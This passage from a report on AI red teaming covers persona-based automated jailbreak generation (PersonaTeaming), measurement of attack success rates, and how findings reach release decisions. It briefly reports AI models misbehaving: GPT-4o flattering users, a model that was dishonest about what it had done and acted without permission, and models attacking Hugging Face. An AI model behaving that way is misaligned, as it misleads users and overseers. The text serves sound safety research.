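The rates in the table also have limits. Most participants were probably better at writing persuasively in their own language, and because the tasks were the same in both languages, they could reuse in one what they had learned in the other. Both underlying models were fairly small, with 27 billion parameters each, so the results may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026. The exercise is still good evidence that a safeguard can hold in one language and fail in another, and that the result in Vietnamese can't be used to predict the result in Malay.

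After the first of these exercises, IMDA wrote that human red teaming and annotation took so many resources that it was looking for ways to automate the testing.

### How PersonaTeaming imitates people

Organisations can add perspectives automatically by having a language model pretend to be many different people. Most automated red teaming starts with a set of harmful requests, called seed prompts, and has a model rewrite them until some succeed. RainbowPlus, one of the leading methods, specifies which category of risk to target and which style of attack to use, such as misspelling, but not who is asking. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from Apple and Carnegie Mellon University, added this.

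A persona is a short description of an imaginary person. The researchers used two kinds. "Expert" personas have a profession, skills and a motive, like a political strategist who wants to influence policy. "User" personas are ordinary people, like a mother in Texas who looks after two small children at home, with details such as age, religion, politics and wealth. The researchers can choose a persona themselves or let the software find one, which it does in four steps:

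1. A language model reads the seed prompt and invents a new persona of the chosen kind.
2. A model scores how well the new persona and the current one suit the prompt, from 0 to 1. It considers their background, behaviour and skills, and whether they offer an unusual angle.
3. The software keeps the persona with the higher score. In a tie it keeps the new one, which stops it from using the same persona again and again.
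4. A model rewrites the prompt as that persona might have put it.

If *s* is the score, *q* the prompt, *a* the current persona and *b* the new one, the software replaces *a* with *b* whenever

s(b, q) ≥ s(a, q)

In one case, the seed prompt was a request for an argument that women are less intelligent than men. Using the political strategist persona, the model rewrote it as a question about how a campaign could selectively interpret scientific studies to promote that idea. The new prompt kept the harmful purpose but added a setting and a plausible reason for the request.

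### The test on six models

The researchers compared RainbowPlus with and without personas. They used up to 150 seed prompts and attacked six models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese Qwen family. GPT-4o both rewrote the prompts and judged the responses. The diversity score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the prompts have fewer words in common. All figures are averages over the six models.

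| Method | Attack success rate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus alone | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| With a political strategist | 21.0% | 0.553 |
| With a historian who disputes accepted history | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| With a stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| With a yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| With generated experts | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| With generated users | 16.0% | 0.670 |

The historian was the most successful persona, probably because placing a request in the past makes it look less dangerous. Generated experts gave the best combination of success and diversity. These gains also depended on RainbowPlus's risk categories and attack styles. When the researchers removed those and used generated experts alone, the success rate fell to 19.0% and diversity to 0.510, below RainbowPlus by itself.

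An earlier version of the work, *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025), reported improvements of up to 144.1%. That figure came from tests where GPT-4o was the only target and also wrote and judged the attacks. Across six models, the largest gain was still a substantial 68%.

The mother and the yoga instructor, the personas closest to ordinary people, both had lower overall success rates than RainbowPlus alone. Deng and colleagues write that such personas worked on smaller models and failed on tougher ones, but some of their figures for individual models don't fit that explanation. The mother raised the success rate on GPT-4o from 11% to 13% and lowered it on the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B from 19% to 17%. These differences are small and may well be noise.

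The researchers suggest that a motive makes an attack more successful, while details such as age and occupation make the prompts more varied. But the expert personas had both more explicit motives and more relevant skills, so the experiment can't separate the effect of motive from the effect of skill. The researchers could easily have tested this by giving the yoga instructor a motive and taking away the strategist's.

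The diversity score is also a weak measure of what a red team needs, because it counts repeated words. Suppose a model poses as a nurse, a farmer and a retired judge and asks for the same fraudulent letter each time. The prompts would mention hospitals, tractors and courtrooms, so the score would go up even though the team had tested only one kind of misuse. The seed prompts came from HarmBench, an existing collection of harmful requests, so the personas mostly varied harms that were already written down.

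### Eleven practitioners and their personas

Deng and colleagues also built a version in which people write the personas and edit the results. They tried it with 11 practitioners who evaluate or red-team generative AI. Each spent about ten minutes rewriting prompts by hand, ten using a tool based on risk categories and attack styles, and thirty using personas.

Ten of the 11 people wrote at least one persona about themselves, usually including their hobbies. When they invented someone else, they gave that person skills, such as a spy who speaks three languages. People writing as "I" held back from the more harmful requests, and one said that it "felt too close". Those writing about an invented character were more willing to make such requests. Using invented characters might therefore protect testers from some of the distress that Kim and colleagues measured in their Korean participants,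 but it also loses some of the personal experience that those participants contributed.

All 11 were surprised by some of the prompts that the software made from their personas. For example, it wrote a request in a product designer's voice for a speech against spending time on accessibility for disabled people, which she would not have thought of herself. The target model wrote the speech. Others used the software's suggestions when they were stuck, and took only the general idea from them.

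Participants who edited the software's prompts more had more successful attacks (correlation 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). The researchers conclude that it is better to improve prompts than to keep adding personas. The advice is sensible, but the study had only 11 participants, and each edit gave them another chance to succeed. Everyone also used the three methods in the same order, so they had already practised for 20 minutes before they reached the personas. The researchers acknowledge this and call for a larger study that varies the order.

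### People compared with software

Software can test far more prompts than people can. When Google DeepMind had one language model attack another in 2022, it tested about ten times as many prompts as Anthropic's crowd of paid workers wrote that year, according to Singh and colleagues. With so many results, the DeepMind researchers could trace one offensive joke to the target model's training data, where it appeared hundreds of times, and they recommended removing it. A few dozen human testers might have seen the joke once or twice without learning why the model produced it.

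Practitioners interviewed by Singh and colleagues in 2023 saw automation as an addition to human work. One doubted that it would ever match human coverage. Another asked how anyone could know that a model acting as the red team "actually is doing the job that you think". Models have improved enormously since then, so the first doubt may no longer hold. The second still applies, because a team can't check whether the software tested for a harm that the team itself can't think of.

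The success rates of human contestants and simulated users are not directly comparable. People in Gray Swan's contest succeeded in 3.4% of their attempts, while PersonaTeaming's generated experts succeeded in 22.3%. But the contestants had to make agents carry out particular harmful actions, and the personas only had to get a response that GPT-4o considered unsafe, from different and mostly older models. A useful comparison would test people and software under the same conditions and count the different harms each found, because a thousand versions of one successful attack teach testers little more than the first.

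Even that comparison would favour people or software depending on the target. Software has an advantage when the goal is clear and a computer can check the result, as with the hidden secrets in Singapore's second challenge. In the first challenge, judging whether a remark about a Korean province was demeaning required someone who knew what Koreans would think.

### Whether a simulated person can replace a real one

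Deng and colleagues write that personas only approximate human perspectives, fall far short of real expertise and lived experience, and are sometimes stereotypical. One practitioner in their study noticed that most of the rewritten prompts sounded as if an outsider describing a group had written them, not a member of it.

A persona can only draw on what the model behind it has learned. The private tutor in Kim and colleagues' study had heard about snobbish parents through his work. A model's training data may include similar accounts, or the model may reproduce a snob from a television drama. Some expertise also depends on knowledge that a model should never learn, such as what allowed the child-safety specialist to recognise an adult survivor's face.

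Adding more personas doesn't solve this if they all run on the same model. Suppose there is a chance *c* that the model knows what it takes to find a certain harm, for example that a word is an insult in one region. If it does, each persona has a chance *p* of using that knowledge. The chance that at least one of *n* personas finds the harm is then:

c × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

The result never exceeds *c*, however large *n* is. The table uses invented values of 40% for *c* and 10% for *p*, which give a single persona a 4% chance. It compares the personas with real people who each have the same 4% chance but know different things.

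| Number of testers | Personas on one model | Independent people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 10 | 26% | 34% |
| 100 | 40% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 40% | Almost 100% |

Real people are never completely independent, so the last column is an overestimate. A team could also raise the limit for the personas by running them on several models with different training data. But with a single model, the team would learn almost nothing from the last 900 personas, and it would be misleading to report that it had tested "1,000 perspectives".

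*STAR* gives another reason to doubt that simulated users can replace human testers. It found that a tester's identity affected how they judged responses but had no clear effect on how well they attacked. PersonaTeaming uses personas only to simulate attackers. GPT-4o judged the responses with the same instructions for every persona, so the method leaves out human variety in judging, where it seems to matter more. Researchers could ask the personas to judge responses too, but they would have to compare those judgements with those of real members of each group before relying on them.

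Simulated people are more useful for testing whether a model treats everyone alike, which doesn't require lived experience. A team can write the same request in the voices of a retired farmer, a student learning English and a busy parent, and see whether the model refuses all three. Real testers would be slower, and their requests would differ in more ways than the one under study. Deng and colleagues recommend reporting the personas that failed to get a harmful response as well as those that succeeded, so that readers don't take the results as a ranking of groups by how well they attack. When the stakes are high, they also want people from the community a persona depicts to review it or help write it.

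The garden shop could combine the two at little cost. It might pay two Polish-speaking customers to spend an afternoon writing down questions they would ask about mould and weedkiller, in the words they would use at home. Software could turn these into several hundred variations and run them again after every update. The two customers would then read a sample of the answers, including some the software had marked as safe.

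## How findings reach, or fail to reach, release decisions

A red team protects people only if somebody acts on its findings. Most red teams cannot fix a product or stop its launch, so a finding has to pass through several other people before it can lead to either. The table shows the path of a finding such as the garden shop bot's leak of a customer's address.

| Step | What should happen | How the finding can get lost |
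|---|---|---|
| Report | The tester records the exchange and the harm | The tester has only a vague unease, or fears annoying the client |
| Severity rating | Somebody judges how serious it is | The rating scheme has no category for this harm |
| Owner | A named person agrees to deal with it | The model's developers and the product team leave it to each other |
| Fix | The owner changes the product | The repair would mean rebuilding the product |
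| Retest | Testers repeat the attack and try variations | The team has moved on to new attacks |
| Launch decision | The person deciding sees what remains unfixed | An average score hides it, or other evidence outweighs it |

At the last step, a company may sensibly decide to launch with a small flaw and repair it later. Losing a finding at an earlier step is worse, since the person approving the launch may never hear of the problem. Losses also compound, so if one in ten of the remaining findings drops out at each of the six steps, only about 53% get through.

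*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes software that automates the first two steps. It saves the attack, the response and a link to the whole conversation, and scores from 0 to 1 how fully the model complied. It combines this score with the type of harm to rate severity from "critical" down to "info". This record makes people less likely to lose a finding or argue about what happened. The method suits harms that appear in a single response, such as instructions for making a weapon, but a chatbot that is slightly too agreeable in every conversation might never give a response that scores highly.

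Majumdar and colleagues write that without a process for tracking problems, fixing them and checking the fixes, red teaming is "merely a performative exercise". Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has such a process. Gillespie and colleagues, who all work at Microsoft, say it is unclear how many of the problems that red teams found have been fixed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Decision-makers can also hear a warning and overrule it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a case in unusual detail. Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy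 in GPT‑4o*.

The fault came from training. OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them using several "reward signals", and adjusts the model to produce more of the answers that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

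Before the launch, the company had the following evidence.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users | They seemed to like it |
| Hands-on sessions by in-house experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off |
| A specific test for sycophancy | Not part of the release process |

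The in-house experts were experienced model designers who chat with each new version to get a feel for it, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". They weren't a red team in the usual sense. OpenAI reserved red teaming for its most advanced models and risky new features, and it doesn't say in its account whether this update was red teamed. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, whereas flattery harms users who have no bad intent. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work wasn't yet part of the release checks.

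Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The warning seems clearer in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries. In the Khaleej Times reprint, a member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone says the team thought the new version felt off and was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The accounts could both be true if the discussion stayed on Slack and never became a formal objection, but OpenAI and the employees each have an interest in their own version.

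OpenAI describes the decision as a choice between good test results and the "subjective flags" of its experts. It launched the update because users who had tried it responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call". The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a summary of the Times investigation, is harsher and says management put engagement first. Users of the new version had been more likely to return each day.

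Interconnects, an AI newsletter, is more sympathetic. It estimates that OpenAI had perhaps hundreds of signals to check, and points out that relying on a feeling seems risky when the other scores look fine. That is a fair description of the dilemma, but the signals weren't independent. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up ratings and also used such ratings in its A/B tests, so a model that had learned to win approval did well in them. The experts' unease deserved more weight than one signal among hundreds, because it was the only evidence from people looking for something other than approval or a good score.

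By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the update had gone wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. The Decoder notes that the restored version had problems with sycophancy too.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems, such as deception or unreliability, block a launch, even on the basis of testers' impressions and even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, give hands-on testing more weight, and announce small updates along with their known limitations.

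### What OpenAI did with later warnings

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two respects. It wasn't always honest about what it had done, and it continued with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. By cancelling the planned October launch, OpenAI gave up releasing a model it considered more capable than its earlier ones.

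The cancellation suggests that OpenAI took the first part of its promise seriously. It doesn't show whether OpenAI would keep the harder part, which is to stop a launch on intuition when test results look good, because researchers in this case could point to poor results from alignment tests.

A day later, the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed executives with a warning months before the company's models attacked Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), The Straits Times' reprint of the article's opening, they were worried that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could come out on time. The two employees said the company added no safeguards afterwards, according to Yang's Chinese-language summary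 of the article (2026). An OpenAI spokesman said the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns.

The promises made in 2025 wouldn't have helped these employees much, because the promises covered what a model does in tests, and the employees were complaining about how the company ran the tests.

### Three obstacles in Chinese organisations

Company post-mortems describe failures that became public, while *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) covers ordinary projects. It draws on interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it, only two of them women. The participants included company employees, testers at outside firms, five university researchers and a risk management expert. They described three obstacles, which often involved tension with the "blue team", the people who defend the system.

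Ren and colleagues call the first obstacle organisational resistance, in which managers reject findings that would require big changes. Eleven participants described red teaming that began only after developers had built the software, when changes were expensive. In one project, testers got a weather-forecasting system to produce fake disaster warnings, which managers at first thought might make good publicity on social media. The testers also got into the underlying system and paused its weather sensors, and the blue team could not repair the flaw. The managers were furious and ordered the attacks to stop because they wanted the blue team to win.

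Organisational inertia means that a red team finds little because its working environment discourages thorough testing. One participant said that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for flaws along the same lines, and so miss what the defenders missed. A manager told another participant to use his imagination because the engineers would already have fixed any attack described online, so the team would not have found out if one still worked.

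The researchers use "mediocracy" to mean doing just enough to satisfy a regulator. A risk expert received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and monitoring firms, and wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat them. At a social media company, four people divided up a similar list and discussed nothing beyond it. A tester at an e-commerce company said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because regulators would go after the least compliant.

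The interviews establish that these things happen, but can't show how often. Ren and colleagues recruited participants through social networks and personal referrals, and more than half had been red teaming for less than a year. Nearly all the accounts come from testers, and the managers they criticise might describe the same events differently. Mediocracy may take a different form in countries where the government doesn't supply lists of forbidden words.

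Resistance to findings is probably the problem that applies most widely across organisations, since it can arise wherever there is a deadline and an expensive repair. In November 2026, for example, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic accused their managers of putting the technology race above safety, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*, The New Voice of Ukraine's summary of an Axios report.

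### How working conditions affect reports

Some findings never reach a manager. Gillespie and colleagues warn that AI companies are increasingly outsourcing red teaming, often overseas. Social media companies did the same with content moderation. A tester whose employer depends on a satisfied client has a reason to soften a report. One participant in Ren and colleagues' study, who worked for an outside firm, said that on the fifth day of a test his boss hinted that the blue team should win, to avoid trouble later.

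Permanent employees have more job security, but they may be unable to refuse an assignment, and confidentiality agreements can prevent them from going public if the company ignores their findings. These agreements have a legitimate purpose, because criminals can use a published attack until the company fixes the flaw, but they also leave testers with nobody outside the company to tell.

Low status makes it even harder for red teamers to argue for unwelcome findings. In one of the Chinese projects, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers, and in another the whole red team consisted of four part-time interns. An intern may well find a serious flaw, but then has to persuade the senior engineer who designed the system.

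The work itself can also be distressing. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red-teamed AI, and interviews with 22. Only nine of those surveyed and seven of those interviewed were red teamers. The red teamers typically spent about 15 hours a week on distressing content, while most of the whole group spent 30 to 40. They struggled particularly with guilt, and could feel worse about themselves the more skilled they were at making a model produce something vile.

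In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) point out that a moderator looks at hateful material, while a red teamer has to play the person who wants it. Knowing that the other party is a machine may not be enough to protect red teamers from stress. They cite an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a simulated learner and showed physical signs of stress, even when the learner communicated only by text. Much of their argument rests on comparisons with other situations and jobs, including acting and war photography. They acknowledge that Anthropic's red teamers in 2022 felt positive about the work.

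Better clinical evidence exists for content moderators. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) used diagnostic interviews and concluded that moderation may put some workers at greater risk of mental health problems. It didn't assess anyone before they started the job, so it can't show that the work caused the problems. The paper suggests that its findings may also matter for red teaming, but Kim and colleagues, who measured distress in Korean participants, note that little psychological research on red teamers exists.

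Distress could change what testers report. One worker told Zhang and colleagues that becoming "hardened" to harmful content can cloud judgement, which suggests that an experienced tester might rate a disturbing answer as less serious than a newcomer would. Coping methods can also limit what testers find. One red teamer liked working from a prepared list of prompts because the prompts weren't their own invention, but a team that uses only the list will miss problems the list doesn't cover. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure either effect.

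Members of targeted groups often carry an extra burden. The same red teamer didn't want "a team full of white guys" testing a feature, but worried about the long-term effect on people who repeatedly read insults about themselves. Gillespie and colleagues suspect that companies rely unfairly on their minority employees for this work. One woman in the Chinese study said that managers had gradually given women all the testing of AI-generated pornography, after men said it harmed their health and sex lives. Her account covers only one workplace. Still, employees may stop reporting harms if they see that noticing them leads to more of the same work.

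Paid online workers may have the least protection. According to *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), they increasingly do similar high-risk tasks, often with little or no warning of what they will see.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

OpenAI's experience offers some support for letting test results delay or cancel a launch. In April 2025 experts were uneasy about GPT-4o's update, but their unease was not formal grounds for blocking it, and OpenAI released it. By September 2026 bad behaviour could stop a release, and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. But these are two decisions at one company, and the attack on Hugging Face that summer had given managers another reason for caution. Management also kept the power to stop a release, and no comparable case shows what happens when testers themselves can delay a launch.

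There is no direct evidence on whether it helps to require managers to give written reasons when they overrule testers, but it would take almost no effort. For the GPT-4o update, managers would have written that users liked it. A reader might then have pointed out that OpenAI had trained the model on users' likes. Managers could still write something bland, so the rule would work best if testers could read the reasons and reply.

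Ren and colleagues recommend more user research, because their participants had only vague ideas about whom they were protecting. Two of their interviews support this. One company surveyed users and found that older people who had received false information from an AI weather service were unlikely to trust it again. Another found that psychological questionnaires that work well in a clinic confused or annoyed people when a chatbot asked the questions. The psychologists advising the company hadn't foreseen this. These examples show that user research can find harms that experts miss, but they don't show that companies then fix them.

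User research has to measure more than whether people like a product. OpenAI's A/B test involved real users and still produced the wrong result. The company's plan to let volunteers try updates early has a similar weakness, since people who enjoy flattery are unlikely to complain about it. Interviewing users some weeks later about decisions they had made after talking to the chatbot would be more likely to reveal harm.

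Ren and colleagues also want red teaming throughout development, when changes are easier to make and managers are less committed to a design. The interviews about late testing make this plausible, though nobody in the study compared early with late testing. The recommendation also conflicts with their finding about inertia, because testers who spend a year alongside the developers will learn to think like them. A company could reduce this problem by using its own staff early on and, before launch, bringing in outsiders who don't know how the developers trained the model.

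Most of the evidence on testers' well-being comes from content moderation. A study cited by Pendse and colleagues found that moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed, but that using counselling services made no significant difference. This is weak evidence against counselling, because the most distressed people may be the most likely to seek it. The finding about colleagues suggests giving testers time to talk to one another and making clear that confidentiality agreements allow them to discuss how the work affects them. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, everyone had access to professional support, but only five of the nine red teamers had used it. Gillespie and colleagues caution against taking low use of such services as a sign of low need, because workers may avoid them out of shame or fear for their jobs.

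Pendse and colleagues also recommend telling testers which safety features resulted from their work. Moderators felt most motivated when they knew they had helped somebody, for example by intervening to save a child, but they seldom heard what happened. Regular updates on each finding would also let the red-team tester who reported the shop's address leak notice if nobody had fixed it and ask why before the launch.

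## How red teaming is evaluated

When the garden shop's team repeated its test after the repairs, the attack success rate fell from 3% to 0.5%, a fair comparison because the team used the same 600 prompts both times. Companies and researchers also use success rates to argue that one model is safer than another, or that one jailbreak is stronger, but those comparisons are often flawed. Even an accurate rate leaves out the failures that nobody looked for, and it can't show whether the testing prevented any harm.

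### When two success rates can be compared

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) set two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must represent quantities worth comparing, and the tests must measure those quantities accurately. Published comparisons of jailbreaks have made much the same mistake as comparing the share of patients alive after two years on a new drug with the share alive after three years on an old one.

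The mistake often lies in the number of attempts. Many studies count a harmful request as a success if any one of several attempts gets a harmful response. The formula for the chance that somebody on a team finds a harm also works for repeated attempts. With *k* independent attempts that each succeed with probability *p*, it becomes:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For an attack that works 5% of the time, the result depends heavily on *k*.

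| Attempts allowed | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 100 | 99% |

Two teams could therefore test the same chatbot with the same attack and accurately report success rates of 5% and 40%. The higher figure is more relevant to a fraudster, who can easily try ten times, and the lower one to a customer who asks a question once.

Chouldechova and colleagues found an uneven comparison in a study of two ways to attack one of Meta's Llama 2 models. One method varied the settings that control how the model chooses its words, and the other added a computer-generated string of characters to the request. The first appeared far better, succeeding on 89% of requests against 31% for the second. But it had 392 attempts at each request, while the second had one. With 392 attempts, even a request that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 98% of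 cases. The first method may still be better, but these figures aren't enough to establish that.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition alone can achieve by sending 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each. They used a setting that made the answers very random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study that allowed about as many attempts, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on the same model, and many of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. Still, anyone proposing a new jailbreak should first check that it works better than asking the same question 50 times.

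An average success rate for one attempt isn't enough to calculate the rate for ten with the formula. Suppose one request in ten works half the time and the others never work. The average for a single attempt is again 5%, but after ten attempts only about 10% of the requests will have succeeded, rather than the 40% the formula gives. A team needs the results for each request, and many studies don't record them in enough detail for anyone to correct the comparison later.

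The choice of requests and the wording of the testers' instructions also matter. The 160 requests came from a collection meant to break AI companies' rules, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten political requests, one clearly broke OpenAI's rules, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. A model that answers most of these ten is mainly being helpful, but the study that used them reported the answers as successful attacks.

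### Errors by the judge

The people or software that judge the responses also make mistakes, and may make more of them with one model than with another. Let *a* be the true success rate, *t* the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and *f* the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. On average, the measured rate will be:

measured rate = t × a + f × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half the attacks on each of two models succeed, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The two middle rows of the table follow from their figures.

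| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful responses caught | 76% | 90% |
| Harmless responses wrongly flagged | 16% | 30% |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

Model B looks considerably more dangerous, although the two models are equally safe. In a similar real case, one research team noticed that its judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

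Judging errors matter most when success is rare. If the shop's annotators catch 80% of harmful responses and wrongly flag 2% of harmless ones, the formula can be turned round to estimate the true rate:

a = (measured rate − f) ÷ (t − f) = (0.03 − 0.02) ÷ (0.80 − 0.02) ≈ 0.013

More than half of the shop's 18 "successes" would then be false alarms. The shop could roughly estimate both error rates by rechecking a few hundred responses, including some that the annotators had marked as safe.

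None of this matters for a red team that is only looking for new problems, as Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge. If the bot reveals one customer's real address to a stranger, the shop has a problem regardless of the success rate.

### The 2024 review and what has changed

The best-known critique of AI red teaming is a 2024 review by Feffer and colleagues, subtitled "Silver Bullet or Security Theater?" Security theatre means precautions that reassure people without making them much safer. The six exercises it covered were tests of Bing Chat, GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Claude, and the public event at DEF CON. The researchers also sorted 104 papers by the risks and methods they covered, and analysed public comments sent to the US standards agency NIST.

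All six exercises found harmful behaviour, but none led the developers to withhold the model. Examples of this behaviour were published for only three exercises, and a full set of attacks for only one. The complete cost was not disclosed for any of the six. It was often impossible to tell whether the developers had dealt with the problems.

The review is less critical than its subtitle suggests. In every case, red teaming revealed harms that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. Feffer and colleagues relied on what organisations had chosen to publish, and they accept that companies may do more in private. They mainly criticise people who present red teaming as the answer to every risk. No exercise stopped a release, but that may be because companies fixed the flaws in time.

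One of their other criticisms is weaker. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with risks whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 only with risks that almost everyone finds unacceptable, such as leaks of private data. The researchers thought this balance took attention away from the undisputed risks. But they counted instructions for building a bomb as disputed, because some people would find it acceptable for a model to give them in some contexts, so a risk they classed as disputed can still be serious.

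Some things have improved since 2024, but comparing red-teaming exercises has not become much easier. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in safety tests, though these were not necessarily red teaming. OpenAI and Microsoft have described how they choose testers, and Singapore's IMDA has published detailed methods and results. In July 2024 Ofcom complained that, without industry standards, evaluators struggled to tell what a good exercise looked like. In 2026 Chouldechova and colleagues still found that papers often defined the attack success rate ambiguously and omitted its calculation from the accompanying code.

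### What a red-team report should disclose

The 2024 review ends with questions to answer before, during and after an exercise. These questions and the recommendations on success rates would together make a reasonable standard for reports. The table shows how the garden shop might have answered some of the questions.

| What readers need to know | The garden shop's answer |
|---|---|
| Which version the team tested, with which safeguards | A nearly finished bot with made-up orders and no filter for questions about mixing chemicals |
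| Which threats it tested | Theft of addresses, unwarranted refunds, dangerous advice and some misuse |
| Which threats it knowingly left out | Requests in languages other than English |
| Who was on the team | A security tester, a chemist and two people from customer service |
| How it counted successes | One attempt for each of 600 prompts, judged by annotators |
| How often the judges were wrong | Nobody checked |
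| What happened afterwards | Restricted access to orders, a new filter, and three successes when the team repeated the prompts |

A company would be most tempted to omit the third and sixth rows. Feffer and colleagues want reports to name important risks that the team knowingly did not test, so that anyone planning to use the model can see whether those risks apply to them. For example, a hospital that wants a chatbot to speak to patients in Polish needs to know if nobody tested it in Polish.

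Publishing a full red-teaming report would help criminals, who could use even a list of untested risks to decide where to look for weaknesses. A company could instead give the full report to a regulator or a large customer and publish a version without the attacks. Feffer and colleagues consider the costs of red teaming fairly safe to publish, however. If companies published them, outside groups could work out whether they could afford to repeat the exercise, and companies could see which kinds of testing were worth the money.

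### Estimating what two teams missed

Two red teams can use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many problems they both missed. Biologists use a similar method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark some, release them, and see how many fish in the next catch are marked.

Suppose, as an illustration, that two teams test the same chatbot separately. The first finds 40 different failures and the second finds 30, of which 12 are the same. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 40 failures, or 30%. If it found 30% of all the failures too, then its 30 finds are 30% of the total, and the total is 100:

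estimated total = (first team's finds × second team's finds) ÷ shared finds = (40 × 30) ÷ 12 = 100

Together the two teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different failures, so an estimated 42 remain unseen. Without this estimate, a manager might assume that two good teams had found nearly everything. The estimate is rough because it depends heavily on how many failures both teams found. With 8 shared finds instead of 12, the estimated total would have been 150 failures instead of 100, and with 16 it would have been 75.

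The calculation assumes that the failures the first team found are no easier for the second team to find than any others. In practice, both teams will tend to find the obvious ones. For example, the chatbot might have 200 failures, 50 easy to find and 150 hard. The first team finds 30 easy and 10 hard ones, and the second finds 20 easy and 10 hard ones. If the teams' results are otherwise independent, they will have about 13 failures in common, nearly all of them easy. The formula then gives a total of about 95, less than half the true number.

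Shared blind spots make the estimate worse still. If the chatbot has another 60 failures that appear only in Polish, and nobody on either team speaks Polish, those failures don't affect the calculation. Two teams with the same training, or two sets of simulated users running on one language model, will find mostly the same failures and seem to have found almost everything. A company that wants a useful estimate should choose a second team as different from the first as possible and give both the same task. If it tells one team to look for privacy leaks and the other to look for hate speech, they will find hardly any of the same failures, and the estimate will be far too high.

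Evaluators also have to decide what counts as one failure. Ten rewordings of a single trick shouldn't count as ten failures, but two different tricks that expose the same address might need separate repairs. The total gives every failure equal weight, so the 42 unseen ones could all be trivial or could include the worst.

### Predicted and actual misuse

Another way to judge a red team is to compare the misuse it expected with the misuse that occurred. An early example is GPT-3, which OpenAI began opening to outside developers in 2020. OpenAI had paid particular attention to influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion, and had designed its rules and monitoring around risks such as misleading political content and malicious code. According to its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), by March 2022 the company had stopped hundreds of people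 or groups from misusing the model for a much wider range of purposes, including promoting dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies.

OpenAI also based one safeguard on a poor guess. It limited the length of text its model could produce because people running earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study found that these limits had little effect on how often users broke the rules. OpenAI came to suspect that short posts drawing attention to misleading content could be more dangerous.

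Google researchers Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied misuse more systematically in *Generative AI Misuse*, analysing 191 reported cases from January 2023 to March 2024. The most common purpose was to influence public opinion (about 27%), followed by making money from products or services (21%) and fraud (18%). OpenAI was therefore right to worry about influence operations, although its list was too short.

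The methods were mostly simple. In nearly nine out of ten cases, people used what the tools could already do, for example to imitate a politician's voice or write fake reviews and articles in bulk. In one of the costliest frauds, criminals imitated several of an employee's colleagues on a video call and got $25 million. Almost all the attacks on AI systems themselves were demonstrations by researchers. Marchal and colleagues found only two exceptions, one of them a tool that lets artists spoil their pictures as training data for image generators.

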